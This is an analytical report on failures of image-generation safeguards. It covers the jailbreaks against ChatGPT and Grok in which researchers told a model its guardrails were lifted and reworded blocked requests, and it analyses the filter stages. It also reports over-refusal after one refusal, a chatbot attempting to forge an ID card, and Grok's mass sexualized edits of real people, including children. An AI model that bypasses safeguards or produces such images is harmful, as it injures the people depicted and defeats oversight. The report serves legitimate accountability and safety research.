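### Older models and programming interfaces

EditSafetyBench tested Gemini and GPT models through application programming interfaces (APIs), and those models are older than the ones in the current consumer products. OpenAI and Google have objected to this kind of test before, in response to a study of chatbot accuracy by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. OpenAI replied that testing through an API did not reflect the usual ChatGPT experience, and Google said the study had used outdated models.

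The objection has some force, because EditSafetyBench cannot show whether checking the upload and prompt together has closed the gap in ChatGPT Images 2.5. But companies build their own apps on the same programming interfaces, and users of those apps get only the protection that the interface and the app provide.

There is some evidence that newer editors can refuse because of the picture alone. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for people to protect harmless photos from unwanted editing by changing them invisibly so that safety classifiers mistake them for forbidden ones. Recent editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI refused to edit more than 88% of the altered photos. All three therefore check uploads in some way, though the result doesn't show how often they catch pictures that really are harmful.

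A chatbot that recognizes a sensitive document may still try to edit it. Dismislab, a fact-checking organization in Bangladesh, uploaded a national identity card to four chatbots and asked them to alter it. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok identified the document in their replies. Claude warned repeatedly that forging such a card is illegal but still tried to replace the photo and personal details, with clumsy results, and refused only to change the signature.

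Newer models may over-block too. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tested image generation from text alone, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. One request that Google's model turned down every time was for a bartender who has just taken an order. Some of the others read more like essay topics than picture descriptions, so the model may have answered in text for reasons unrelated to safety.

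### When one refusal leads to more

All of these tests except the one with several rounds of editing treat each request as separate. In a chatbot, an earlier upload stays in the conversation and can affect what happens next.

In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) tested the ChatGPT web app by hand on 14 November 2025, when it ran on GPT-5.1. In each of 30 test sessions, DeVilling uploaded a photo from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark. ChatGPT refused, and also refused a second request for a new picture of the room that did not copy the photo. DeVilling then made four harmless requests for new pictures (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup) and one for a short computer program. Ten control sessions contained only these last five requests.

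ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless picture requests in the test sessions and none of the 40 in the control sessions. It wrote the program every time. It refused the coffee cup request, which has nothing to do with property photos, in all 30 test sessions.

The difference is far too large to be chance. Requests in the same conversation are not independent, so counting each session once is safer. All 30 test sessions contained at least three refusals, and none of the control sessions contained any. That split would occur at random about once in 850 million tries.

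The cause of the refusals is less certain. The control sessions lacked an upload, a request to remove a watermark and an earlier refusal, and any of the three could be responsible. Two more sets of sessions would help separate these possible causes, one starting with a harmless upload and a successful edit, and the other starting with a refused text-only request.

DeVilling suggests that ChatGPT may have marked the whole conversation after the first refusal, or that its filter may have read the earlier messages along with each new request and treated them as one task. In 13 of the test sessions, ChatGPT's replies gave the earlier requests as the reason for refusing, but a chatbot's explanations of how its filters work are unreliable.

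DeVilling also reports that the effect did not fade over roughly ten minutes, the length of the longest sessions. This claim is weaker because the refusals listed for the three time periods add up to 117 instead of 116, and DeVilling did not systematically record times for the first 20 sessions.

If the filter checked the whole conversation, the refusals were a side effect of a useful safeguard. A filter needs the earlier messages to detect a forbidden picture built up through a series of small edits, as in the *UniSAFE* test. It also needs to detect when the user has moved on to an unrelated request, such as a coffee cup. OpenAI announced its next image system, Images 1.5, a month after these sessions, so ChatGPT may no longer behave this way.

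## Requests to restore a photo that was not there

In May 2026, people on the social network X began sharing strange pictures that ChatGPT had produced when they asked it to restore a photo without attaching one. The chatbot had invented a picture and presented it as the restored version, an example of the absent-upload problem in a consumer product. Researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, then changed the wording of the request slightly and reported that ChatGPT produced pictures of severe injuries and sexual violence.

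### May to July 2026

In the Android Authority article *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) traces the trend to a post by X user Kris Kashtanova. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 8 May. Other users tried the request and replied with their results, many of them frightening. According to *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a report by TechNews in Taiwan, the wording of the request discouraged the chatbot from asking for the missing file, which would have been the correct response.

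Mindgard tested the request in early May, so it must have started at about the time of Kashtanova's post. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* says that changing a word or two was enough to turn creepy pictures into scenes of torture and sexual abuse. Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI that month and received an automated reply, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, which retells a BBC investigation. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the request, but they got around the block with minor changes.

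The BBC published its story on 18 June, after its journalists had reviewed examples of the pictures. They showed invented adults, including a man with a severe head injury and a frightened woman, tied up and gagged. OpenAI said it had investigated the trend and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard's researchers said that further small changes still produced disturbing pictures.

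InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quoted OpenAI's response to the BBC on 18 June. A later account, Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), wrongly places that response after Mindgard's first public post, which it dates to 22 June.

On 14 July, Mindgard wrote that a follow-up test had found the same behaviour in ChatGPT. Axios reported the same day that the technique also worked on Grok. Mindgard had found the Grok problem on 11 June and reported it to xAI the next day, again receiving an automated reply. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) described security researchers' finding that recent image models from OpenAI and Google could still be led to produce nude pictures.

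### A missing photo and a blank one

Gangwar tried the original request on ChatGPT and Gemini in early June, both with nothing attached and with a plain white image.

| | Nothing attached | Blank white image attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Replied that there was no image, even when Gangwar insisted there was | Invented strange and sometimes disgusting pictures |
| Gemini | Invented pictures, most of them odd but fairly harmless | Returned the same white image |

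ChatGPT failed when the image was blank, and Gemini failed when there was no file. ChatGPT seems to have detected whether a file had arrived, but not whether it contained anything. Gemini handled the white image correctly, perhaps because an editor that starts from white pixels and finds nothing to repair will return white pixels. Without a file, it had no pixels to start from and may have treated the request as one for a new picture. These explanations are guesses, since Gangwar could observe the systems only from the outside. Still, the results suggest that a developer needs both of the simple software checks described earlier, one for a missing file and one for a blank image.

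The third picture Gemini invented was much worse than the others. Gangwar thought it bordered on illegal, and Android Authority did not publish it, so readers can't judge it. Gangwar doesn't give the total number of attempts. If there were three, the true rate of such pictures could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

When Gangwar questioned ChatGPT about one of its pictures, it replied that the scene was a hallucination and that it should have said there was nothing to restore. The reply doesn't show whether ChatGPT recognized the blank image before it called the generator or only when asked. In Hong and Quan's experiments with blank images, some models apparently detected the blank and made up an answer anyway.

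It is also unclear why ChatGPT detected the missing attachment in Gangwar's test, although other users who attached nothing had received invented pictures. OpenAI may already have started blocking the original request, as Mindgard's researchers suspected. Or the results may vary between attempts, as they did when Datta and colleagues sent identical requests to an OpenAI image model.

### What Mindgard tested

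Reports disagree about whether Mindgard attached an image. Adepu writes in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* that the researchers provided none, and InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026) agrees. Malwarebytes describes asking ChatGPT to restore "a random image" while trying to persuade it that the original was extremely graphic, which suggests that the researchers supplied a real picture. Mindgard's July post doesn't mention an attachment.

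Most likely no photo was attached. Mindgard had started from a request already known to work without a file, and the Malwarebytes description could be a loose summary of the same request. Whether there was a photo matters little for judging the image check, which would have been right to pass an ordinary picture too. It matters more for explaining the model's behaviour. If ChatGPT had received a real photo, it would have had to ignore it to produce an unrelated crime scene, which is a stranger mistake than inventing an image when none was supplied.

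It is also unclear which image generator made the pictures. IBTimes UK attributes the pictures the BBC reviewed only to GPT-5.4, which InternetUA describes as the second most recent public version at the time. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* calls GPT-5.4 an image generation system, but it is a chat model, and the image generator it used was probably Images 2.0. Anyone repeating the test would need to know both models and which filters were active that day.

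CybersecAsia also writes that the failure occurred despite safeguards added after disclosures in January 2026. It is probably referring to a different finding, which Mindgard published in February. Mindgard's researchers got ChatGPT to produce nude pictures and then add the faces of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard reported that an altered version of the method still worked.

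A more important disagreement is over how innocent the request was. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, a computing professor at Lancaster University, called it "perfectly innocent-looking". Yet according to Mindgard's July post, the researchers told the model its guardrails had been lifted. Both descriptions can be partly right, because the request did not ask for violence or sex, but telling a model that the rules no longer apply hints fairly strongly at what kind of picture to expect. The original request was much milder, so Gangwar's results are better evidence than Mindgard's of what someone might come across by accident.

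### What each check could see

The chat model had the first chance to stop the request by asking the user to attach the missing photo, as ChatGPT did in half of Gangwar's test. Doing so would have been more a matter of competence than safety, since it requires no judgment about violence.

A check on the user's words would have found no forbidden subject, and passing the original request was arguably the right decision. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to get around its safety systems, so a classifier trained to recognize such attempts might have flagged Mindgard's version, but one trained only to look for descriptions of gore or nudity would not have.

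The upload check received either no image or a white rectangle. In its response to the BBC, OpenAI mentioned safeguards that prevent users from uploading forbidden content, but these could not have helped here. Checking the upload and the text together would not necessarily have helped either. Such a check might have detected that a request to restore a photo came without a photo, but that doesn't violate any content policy.

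A chat model can write its own description of a picture when it calls the image generator. If ChatGPT turned the vague request into a description of a crime scene, a check on that description could also have caught the problem before the picture was generated. If ChatGPT passed on the user's words almost unchanged, the violence first appeared in the finished picture, and only the output check could have stopped it.

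ChatGPT gave one of the pictures the title "Grim crime scene aftermath", according to IBTimes UK's account of the BBC's findings. If it wrote the title before generating the picture, the system had a written warning about the content. If it wrote the title afterwards, some model had recognized what the picture showed, and the user received it anyway. Either way, the system could describe the content, though a model that can describe a scene may still misjudge its safety.

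### Three explanations

The first explanation is that the model used cues in the request to invent the missing photo. Gangwar suspects that the cause was an instruction to create an image combined with a ban on asking questions. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the violent results, emphasizes the training data and argues that the invented people are based on pictures of real people. These ideas are compatible, since the wording could steer the model towards a certain kind of picture, and the training data would determine what such a picture looks like.

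The evidence for gap-filling is good. Gap-filling accounts for the surreal pictures many users received, and for the change from creepy to violent pictures when Mindgard altered a few words. It also fits the earlier experiments with absent and blank images. It explains where the pictures came from, but not why they reached the user.

A second explanation is that the output check examined these pictures and missed them, which could happen even if it was working normally. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, the output check missed 17% of the forbidden pictures that the prompt check had also missed. If Mindgard's request always passed the prompt check and produced 20 forbidden pictures, an output check with that miss rate would stop 16 or 17 of them, and the researchers would still see three or four. If they published only those, the filter would appear to have stopped nothing.

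Mindgard chose which pictures to show and has not published the number of attempts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it succeeded once in two attempts or once in two hundred. The company sells security testing, and its July post advises organizations to get independent testing of the kind it offers, so it has a commercial reason to publicize alarming results. None of this makes the pictures less real. The BBC reviewed examples, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and did not deny the findings in the statement IBTimes UK quotes. The basic claim is also plausible because the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested.

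The output check may also have recognized the violence and allowed it. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT rules out erotica and extreme gore but makes exceptions for contexts such as science, history, news and art. A realistic crime-scene photo that someone apparently wants restored could look like a historical document. In that case, the user's story about the picture would have misled the model, and better image recognition would not have helped. This explanation is less plausible for the pictures that combined violence with sexual content.

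The third explanation is that no effective output check ran. For example, the check could have timed out and the system could have released the picture anyway. Nudity and gore are among the easier things for an image classifier to detect, so if the pictures were as explicit as Mindgard describes, it is surprising that a working filter passed them. But OpenAI's documents from April describe a check on every finished picture, which caught most of the forbidden ones in the company's own test. If the check was completely absent, the absence would have had to be temporary or limited to certain requests.

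The public evidence supports the first explanation but can't distinguish between the other two, because a picture that a filter missed looks the same as one that no filter checked. If Mindgard had sent the same request 100 times and recorded each result, even a few pictures blocked after generation would have shown that the output check was running at least some of the time. Researchers could run part of this test through OpenAI's programming interface, where error messages sometimes identify the stage of a block, although the interface may not use the same filters as ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer the question directly from its logs.

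### What OpenAI may have changed

OpenAI has not described its new safeguards in detail. The phrase "this type of prompt" suggests a change to the checks on wording. Mindgard reached a similar conclusion after a slightly different request still worked in its follow-up test. It thinks OpenAI added a simple classifier and did not change the model's underlying tendency.

This is a reasonable inference, but the continued failures don't prove it. A better output check would also miss some pictures, and a tester who keeps trying would eventually find them. To distinguish the two fixes, Mindgard would need to compare success rates before and after the change. A filter that recognizes particular wording should block the old request almost every time but rarely block new versions, while an improved output check should reduce the success rate of both.

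Adepu reports that OpenAI was also working on a more basic fix, which was to have ChatGPT ask for a missing image instead of inventing one. The statement quoted by IBTimes UK doesn't mention this plan, so the plan is less certain than the added safeguards. It would help people who forget to attach a file and block the method that made the original request famous. It would not help with a blank image, which ChatGPT got wrong in Gangwar's test, unless ChatGPT also learned to recognize one.

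### The same technique on Grok

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports Mindgard's finding that Grok would produce pictures of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction about the content. Axios reviewed the prompt and saw a video of the technique still working the weekend before publication. But when Axios tried it, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

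Both accounts may be accurate. If the request worked one time in ten, someone who tried it five times would get only refusals 59% of the time. But the claim is hard to assess, since "eventually" could mean the tenth attempt or the five-hundredth. Grok's developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not respond to Axios's questions.

It is also harder to say what counts as a failure on Grok than on ChatGPT. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT generally rules out erotica, but Grok's terms of service warn that replies may involve sexual situations or violence if a user chooses certain features or uses suggestive language. Grok's developer might therefore allow a nude picture of an invented adult. A clearer sign of failure would be a user receiving such a picture without asking for one.

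Mindgard reports that ChatGPT's pictures resembled real crime-scene photos, while Grok's looked more like stills from horror films or professional magazine shoots. Garraghan told Axios that the companies' training material could explain the difference. The generators' default styles could also explain it, and pictures selected by Mindgard aren't enough to determine the cause. Mindgard also says the request works on a variety of other models, but its July post gives results only for ChatGPT and Grok.

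Garraghan also said that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, and predicted that more testing would probably turn up pictures serious enough to interest the police. The deepfake claim is easier to believe, given Mindgard's earlier work with the faces of public figures, but it describes a different situation. The generator would normally need a photo to copy a private person's face, and the upload checks could examine that photo.

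## Grok's edits of real people's photos, and what investigators found

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to edit photos of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok did so on a huge scale and published many of the resulting images on X, including some of children. These requests came with photos, unlike those in the ChatGPT case a few months later, when users asked ChatGPT to restore a photo they had not attached and the upload check had nothing to examine.

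### From a new button to a flood of pictures

The fullest official account of the feature is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. Elon Musk's SpaceX has owned both xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, since February 2026.

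People can use Grok through a chatbot inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread. Pictures that @Grok makes in a public thread are public by default, while those made in the other two ways stay private unless the user shares a link or posts them.

The @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including ones that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and post the result on X.

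A user therefore didn't need to upload anything. They could click the button or tag @Grok under a photo that a stranger had already posted. Grok then used that photo as it would an upload, and a filter could have examined it in the same way.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, traces the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, dates the start of the surge to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the one-click editing feature.

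Most of the people pictured were probably not famous. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found recognizable public figures in only 6% of a large collection of Grok's images. An AI model identified the public figures, and it may have missed minor celebrities.

On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualized clothing, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. A few days later it posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot generates the account's posts, and nothing suggests that it had access to the filters' records, so the second post is not evidence of which check failed or whether anyone was fixing it. However, xAI later told the Canadian investigators that it had started looking into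 the problem on 28 December.

### Three counts with three definitions

The three groups that counted the pictures each collected images Grok had posted on X and used AI models to label them. None of them had xAI's internal records.

| | Bouchaud | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December – 1 January | 29 December – 8 January | 31 December – 8 January |
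| Images labelled | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1–7 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualized, photorealistic images of anyone | Sexualized images of women |
| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Images in the whole period | No estimate | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Estimated sexualized images | No estimate | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The 53% figure covers images showing "minimal attire", meaning clothing such as underwear or a bikini. It would include an ordinary beach picture, so it is not the share of images that were explicit. Bouchaud used a small Gemini model to label the images and checked 100 of them by hand, which is enough to reveal a large error but leaves a margin of about ten percentage points. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the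 report represents everything Grok produced.

The Center chose its 20,000 images at random, so it could scale up the result, with each image representing about 231 on X. The AI tool labelled 12,995 of them as sexualized, which gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images on X (12,995 × 231).

With a random sample this large, chance would shift the 65% by less than a percentage point. Labelling mistakes matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool, but that score doesn't show whether the tool flagged too many images or too few. If the tool caught every sexualized image but also flagged some harmless ones, the true total could be as low as 2.7 million. If it flagged only sexualized images but missed some, the total could be as high as 3.3 million. These limits assume that the tool was as accurate on the sample as in the Center's own check.

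The estimate for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children and confirmed by hand that the people in them were clearly under 18. Multiplying by 231 gives about 23,000, but with so small a count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls this "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition includes swimwear, so some of the pictures may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

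In Bouchaud's collection, Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the collection, compared with the Center's 0.5%. The periods they studied overlap by only four days, and the Center also counted sexual poses in ordinary clothes. Gemini may also have misclassified some children as adults, in which case nobody would have checked those images by hand.

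Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to classify each image as sexual or not, then reviewed a selection by hand. Links in the article suggest that the second was OpenAI's moderation model.

Conger and colleagues' total is more than a million lower than the Center's. The two extra days explain little of the gap, because applying the Center's 65% rate to 4.4 million images still gives about 2.9 million. The exclusion of men from Conger and colleagues' count explains more. In Bouchaud's collection, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's sexualized images, about 53% of its sample would show sexualized women, which is still more than the 41% in the lower estimate. The rest of the difference probably comes from how sexualized images were defined, since the Center counted any swimwear and a classifier may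 give a plain swimsuit a low score. Conger and colleagues also describe their estimate as conservative.

None of these counts measured consent. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether a picture started from a photo, whether the photo was already sexual, or whether the person had agreed. In Bouchaud's collection of posts, almost all mentions of @Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. Many of these replies only asked Grok a question, so the percentage doesn't apply directly to edits, but it makes it likely that strangers requested a large share of the pictures.

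### The January restrictions and the tests that followed

X's first change, on 8 January (9 January by some accounts), was to limit image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* calls this a minor step. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make requests without filtering the requests themselves. xAI later told the Canadian investigators that it had also blocked @Grok that day from responding to requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people.

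On 14 January X announced two more limits. The @Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, which according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* applied to all users, including paying ones, in every country. X would also "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes. AFP reported that this block covered all Grok and X users in places where such images were illegal. Jones noted for the broadcaster DW that X did not name those places.

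On X itself, the restrictions had a clear effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of the drop must have happened before the second announcement could have had much effect. The cause could be the block that xAI described, a change in who used @Grok after the paywall, or both. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

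AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than @Grok, including full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January it was still finding Grok pictures of people who appeared to be minors. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of Grok users' content from mid-January. But outsiders can see pictures made on the website or app only if users share them, and users may share explicit ones more often, so the finding is weak evidence of what a typical user asked for.

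The companies and the journalists disagree about what the January restrictions covered. Conger and colleagues wrote that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website. xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had applied the same restrictions there for all users on 14 January, but if it did, they often failed.

Nine reporters ran the most direct test, described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Irish Examiner's longer version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, explains that the reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

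Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of the 55 prompts (82%) that reporters gave it between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok did so for 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

The improvement between the two rounds could be chance. If nothing had changed and every prompt were independent, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in six. But some prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation, so they weren't fully independent. The first round also began on the day xAI says it extended its measures to the chatbot, so a few of the early prompts may have gone to the old system.

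Grok produced no sexualized picture of the person for 24 of the 98 prompts, but it responded that the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it returned nothing, gave a generic error or generated a picture of a different person. An outsider cannot tell whether a filter was responsible for those results. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts every time.

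Blocking new images doesn't remove those already online. Red Hot Cyber reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X, and that some images remained available by direct link after X had removed the post. In the summer, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit pictures still on xAI's platform. A picture found in June may date from January, so this shows that xAI had not removed all the old material, but not necessarily that its filters were still failing.

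### What the Canadian Privacy Commissioner found

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened complaints against both companies on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. He found that they had broken the law in two ways. They used people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate.

The companies had argued that users were responsible because they chose the photos and wrote the prompts. Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as part of a business. He accepted that checking the consent of everyone in a photo might be impractical on a service like X, but reasoned that in that case the companies needed strong safeguards to stop such pictures altogether.

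#### Filters

xAI said it already had several safeguards in place before the scandal. They included filters on the input and the output, with classifiers that looked for keywords such as "child", as well as content moderation and hash lists of known child sexual abuse material. The published report gives no thresholds or error rates and doesn't explain whether a classifier examined uploaded photos, beyond comparing images with the hash lists.

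These tools are poorly suited to the problem. An ordinary holiday photo isn't on any list of known abuse images. A keyword check works only if the user types the keyword, and someone editing a photo doesn't need to describe who is in it.

Bouchaud found that plain words for clothing and its removal were among the most common in requests sent to @Grok. Another request openly asked Grok to replace a Nazi flag with that of the Islamic State group. Bouchaud took such wording as a sign of insufficient input filtering. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with harmless-sounding words, and some users probably did.

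xAI's later improvements also suggest what had been missing. It told the Commissioner that it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. It was also testing a system that would take the context of a prompt into account. A filter that already handled these things well would not have needed such changes, though xAI may only have been strengthening checks that existed in a weaker form.

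#### Late and incomplete privacy assessments

A privacy impact assessment reviews how a product might harm people's privacy, and is ideally finished before launch. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the image model added to Grok in December 2024, but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine launched and two months after the scandal.

According to the updated document, the events of December showed "the effectiveness of" the company's incident response protocol. Dufresne disagreed. The companies started their crisis protocol on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures. The Center's count of about 3 million sexualized images covers almost exactly that period.

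xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account only offered another way to reach existing features. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered a separate assessment necessary because @Grok published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread.

xAI's assessment had in fact foreseen that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. One of its answers was to limit how much people could do without logging in, so that it could link most misuse to an account and ban the user. That might deter a few determined offenders. It was a poor defence against thousands of ordinary users making such requests in public under their own accounts, a possibility that xAI had not considered. It rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

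#### Missing numbers

In March, X Corp. told the investigators that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not state the starting number, so the number remaining could still be very large. It also reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada, but that figure does not measure how many such pictures Canadians could see.

xAI provided no figures for its website and app because, it said, it had no reliable way to produce them. A company that cannot count the harmful pictures it generates cannot measure its filters' miss rate either.

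Dufresne relied on the companies' written answers and public sources. The office did not run its own tests of Grok or take a position on the number of images. Its conclusion that the safeguards were insufficient therefore rests mainly on how much got past them.

#### Recommendations and replies

The Commissioner made five recommendations:

1. Suspend Grok Imagine in all products until the companies can show that the safeguards are sufficient.
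2. Within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image tools and other new products.
3. Provide a yearly audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work.
4. Within six months, document regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards.
5. Report within three months on planned improvements, such as clearer warnings to users and more evaluation before release.

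The companies disputed the findings and refused to suspend Grok Imagine, but agreed to the other four recommendations and promised quarterly reports with evidence. By then xAI had also blocked users without a paid subscription from generating images and videos in the Imagine section of its app and website, and limited what they could make in the chat section.

Dufresne judged the complaints well-founded and not resolved, because the companies had not shown that the new safeguards worked. Current law doesn't allow the Commissioner to issue orders, and he has asked for the power to impose fines, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

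### Open cases and unproven allegations

The Canadian report contains findings, but the British and EU proceedings had not produced any on Grok by early December 2026. The American lawsuits contain allegations that the states still have to prove.

| Proceeding | Started | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Privacy Commissioner | 15 January 2026 | Violations found on 11 June, not resolved |
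| Britain, Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | Open, narrowed on 14 October |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Open |
| Oregon and Virginia against SpaceX | November 2026 | Lawsuits filed |

Ofcom, Britain's regulator for online platforms, is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures on 15 January but kept the case open. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control. These tests could give much better evidence than the reporters' 98 prompts.

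According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case now focuses on X's duty to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault that had shown some age-restricted material to unverified accounts, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe X broke the remaining rules, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

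The law limits how far Ofcom's case against the social network X can go. Many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the Online Safety Act, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, and testers found the most explicit pictures on Grok's own website and app.

The European Commission is asking a question much like Dufresne's, whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason for investigating rather than a verdict. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, requires a special report before a platform introduces a feature that greatly changes its risks. According to Jones, a senior Commission official told reporters that there were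 grounds to believe X had not made one.

On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as still undecided. Her study of X's three annual risk reports found that none assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. X may argue that Grok is a separate service and didn't belong in the reports. Vergnolle considers Grok either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have included it.

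According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools and on systems that can generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the version agreed in May also covers putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. Under that wording, a regulator could act against a general image editor without proving that its developer wanted it to undress people.

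Intent is central to the American lawsuits. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia accuse SpaceX of deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users. X replied that the people responsible had worked hard to get around its protections and that it had promptly tightened them. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that xAI has also sued one of its own users over child sexual abuse material.

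### Filter failure or product choice?

The pictures of children are the clearest case of filter failure. xAI's rules prohibited sexualizing children and the company had filters meant to prevent it, but Grok still produced sexualized pictures of them. The failure was probably avoidable, because Bouchaud found such pictures by using a small, general-purpose model to estimate ages and look for minimal clothing, then checking the results by hand. A similar check on Grok's output would have missed some of them, but it could have held back many before publication.

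For pictures of adults in bikinis or underwear, the evidence points more towards a choice to allow them than a filter failure. xAI's rules prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner", and a bikini picture isn't necessarily pornographic. A filter that applied this rule perfectly could have let most of these pictures through. X announced an explicit rule against such edits only on 14 January. Its geoblock applied only where the pictures were illegal, which implies that X was prepared to allow some of them elsewhere.

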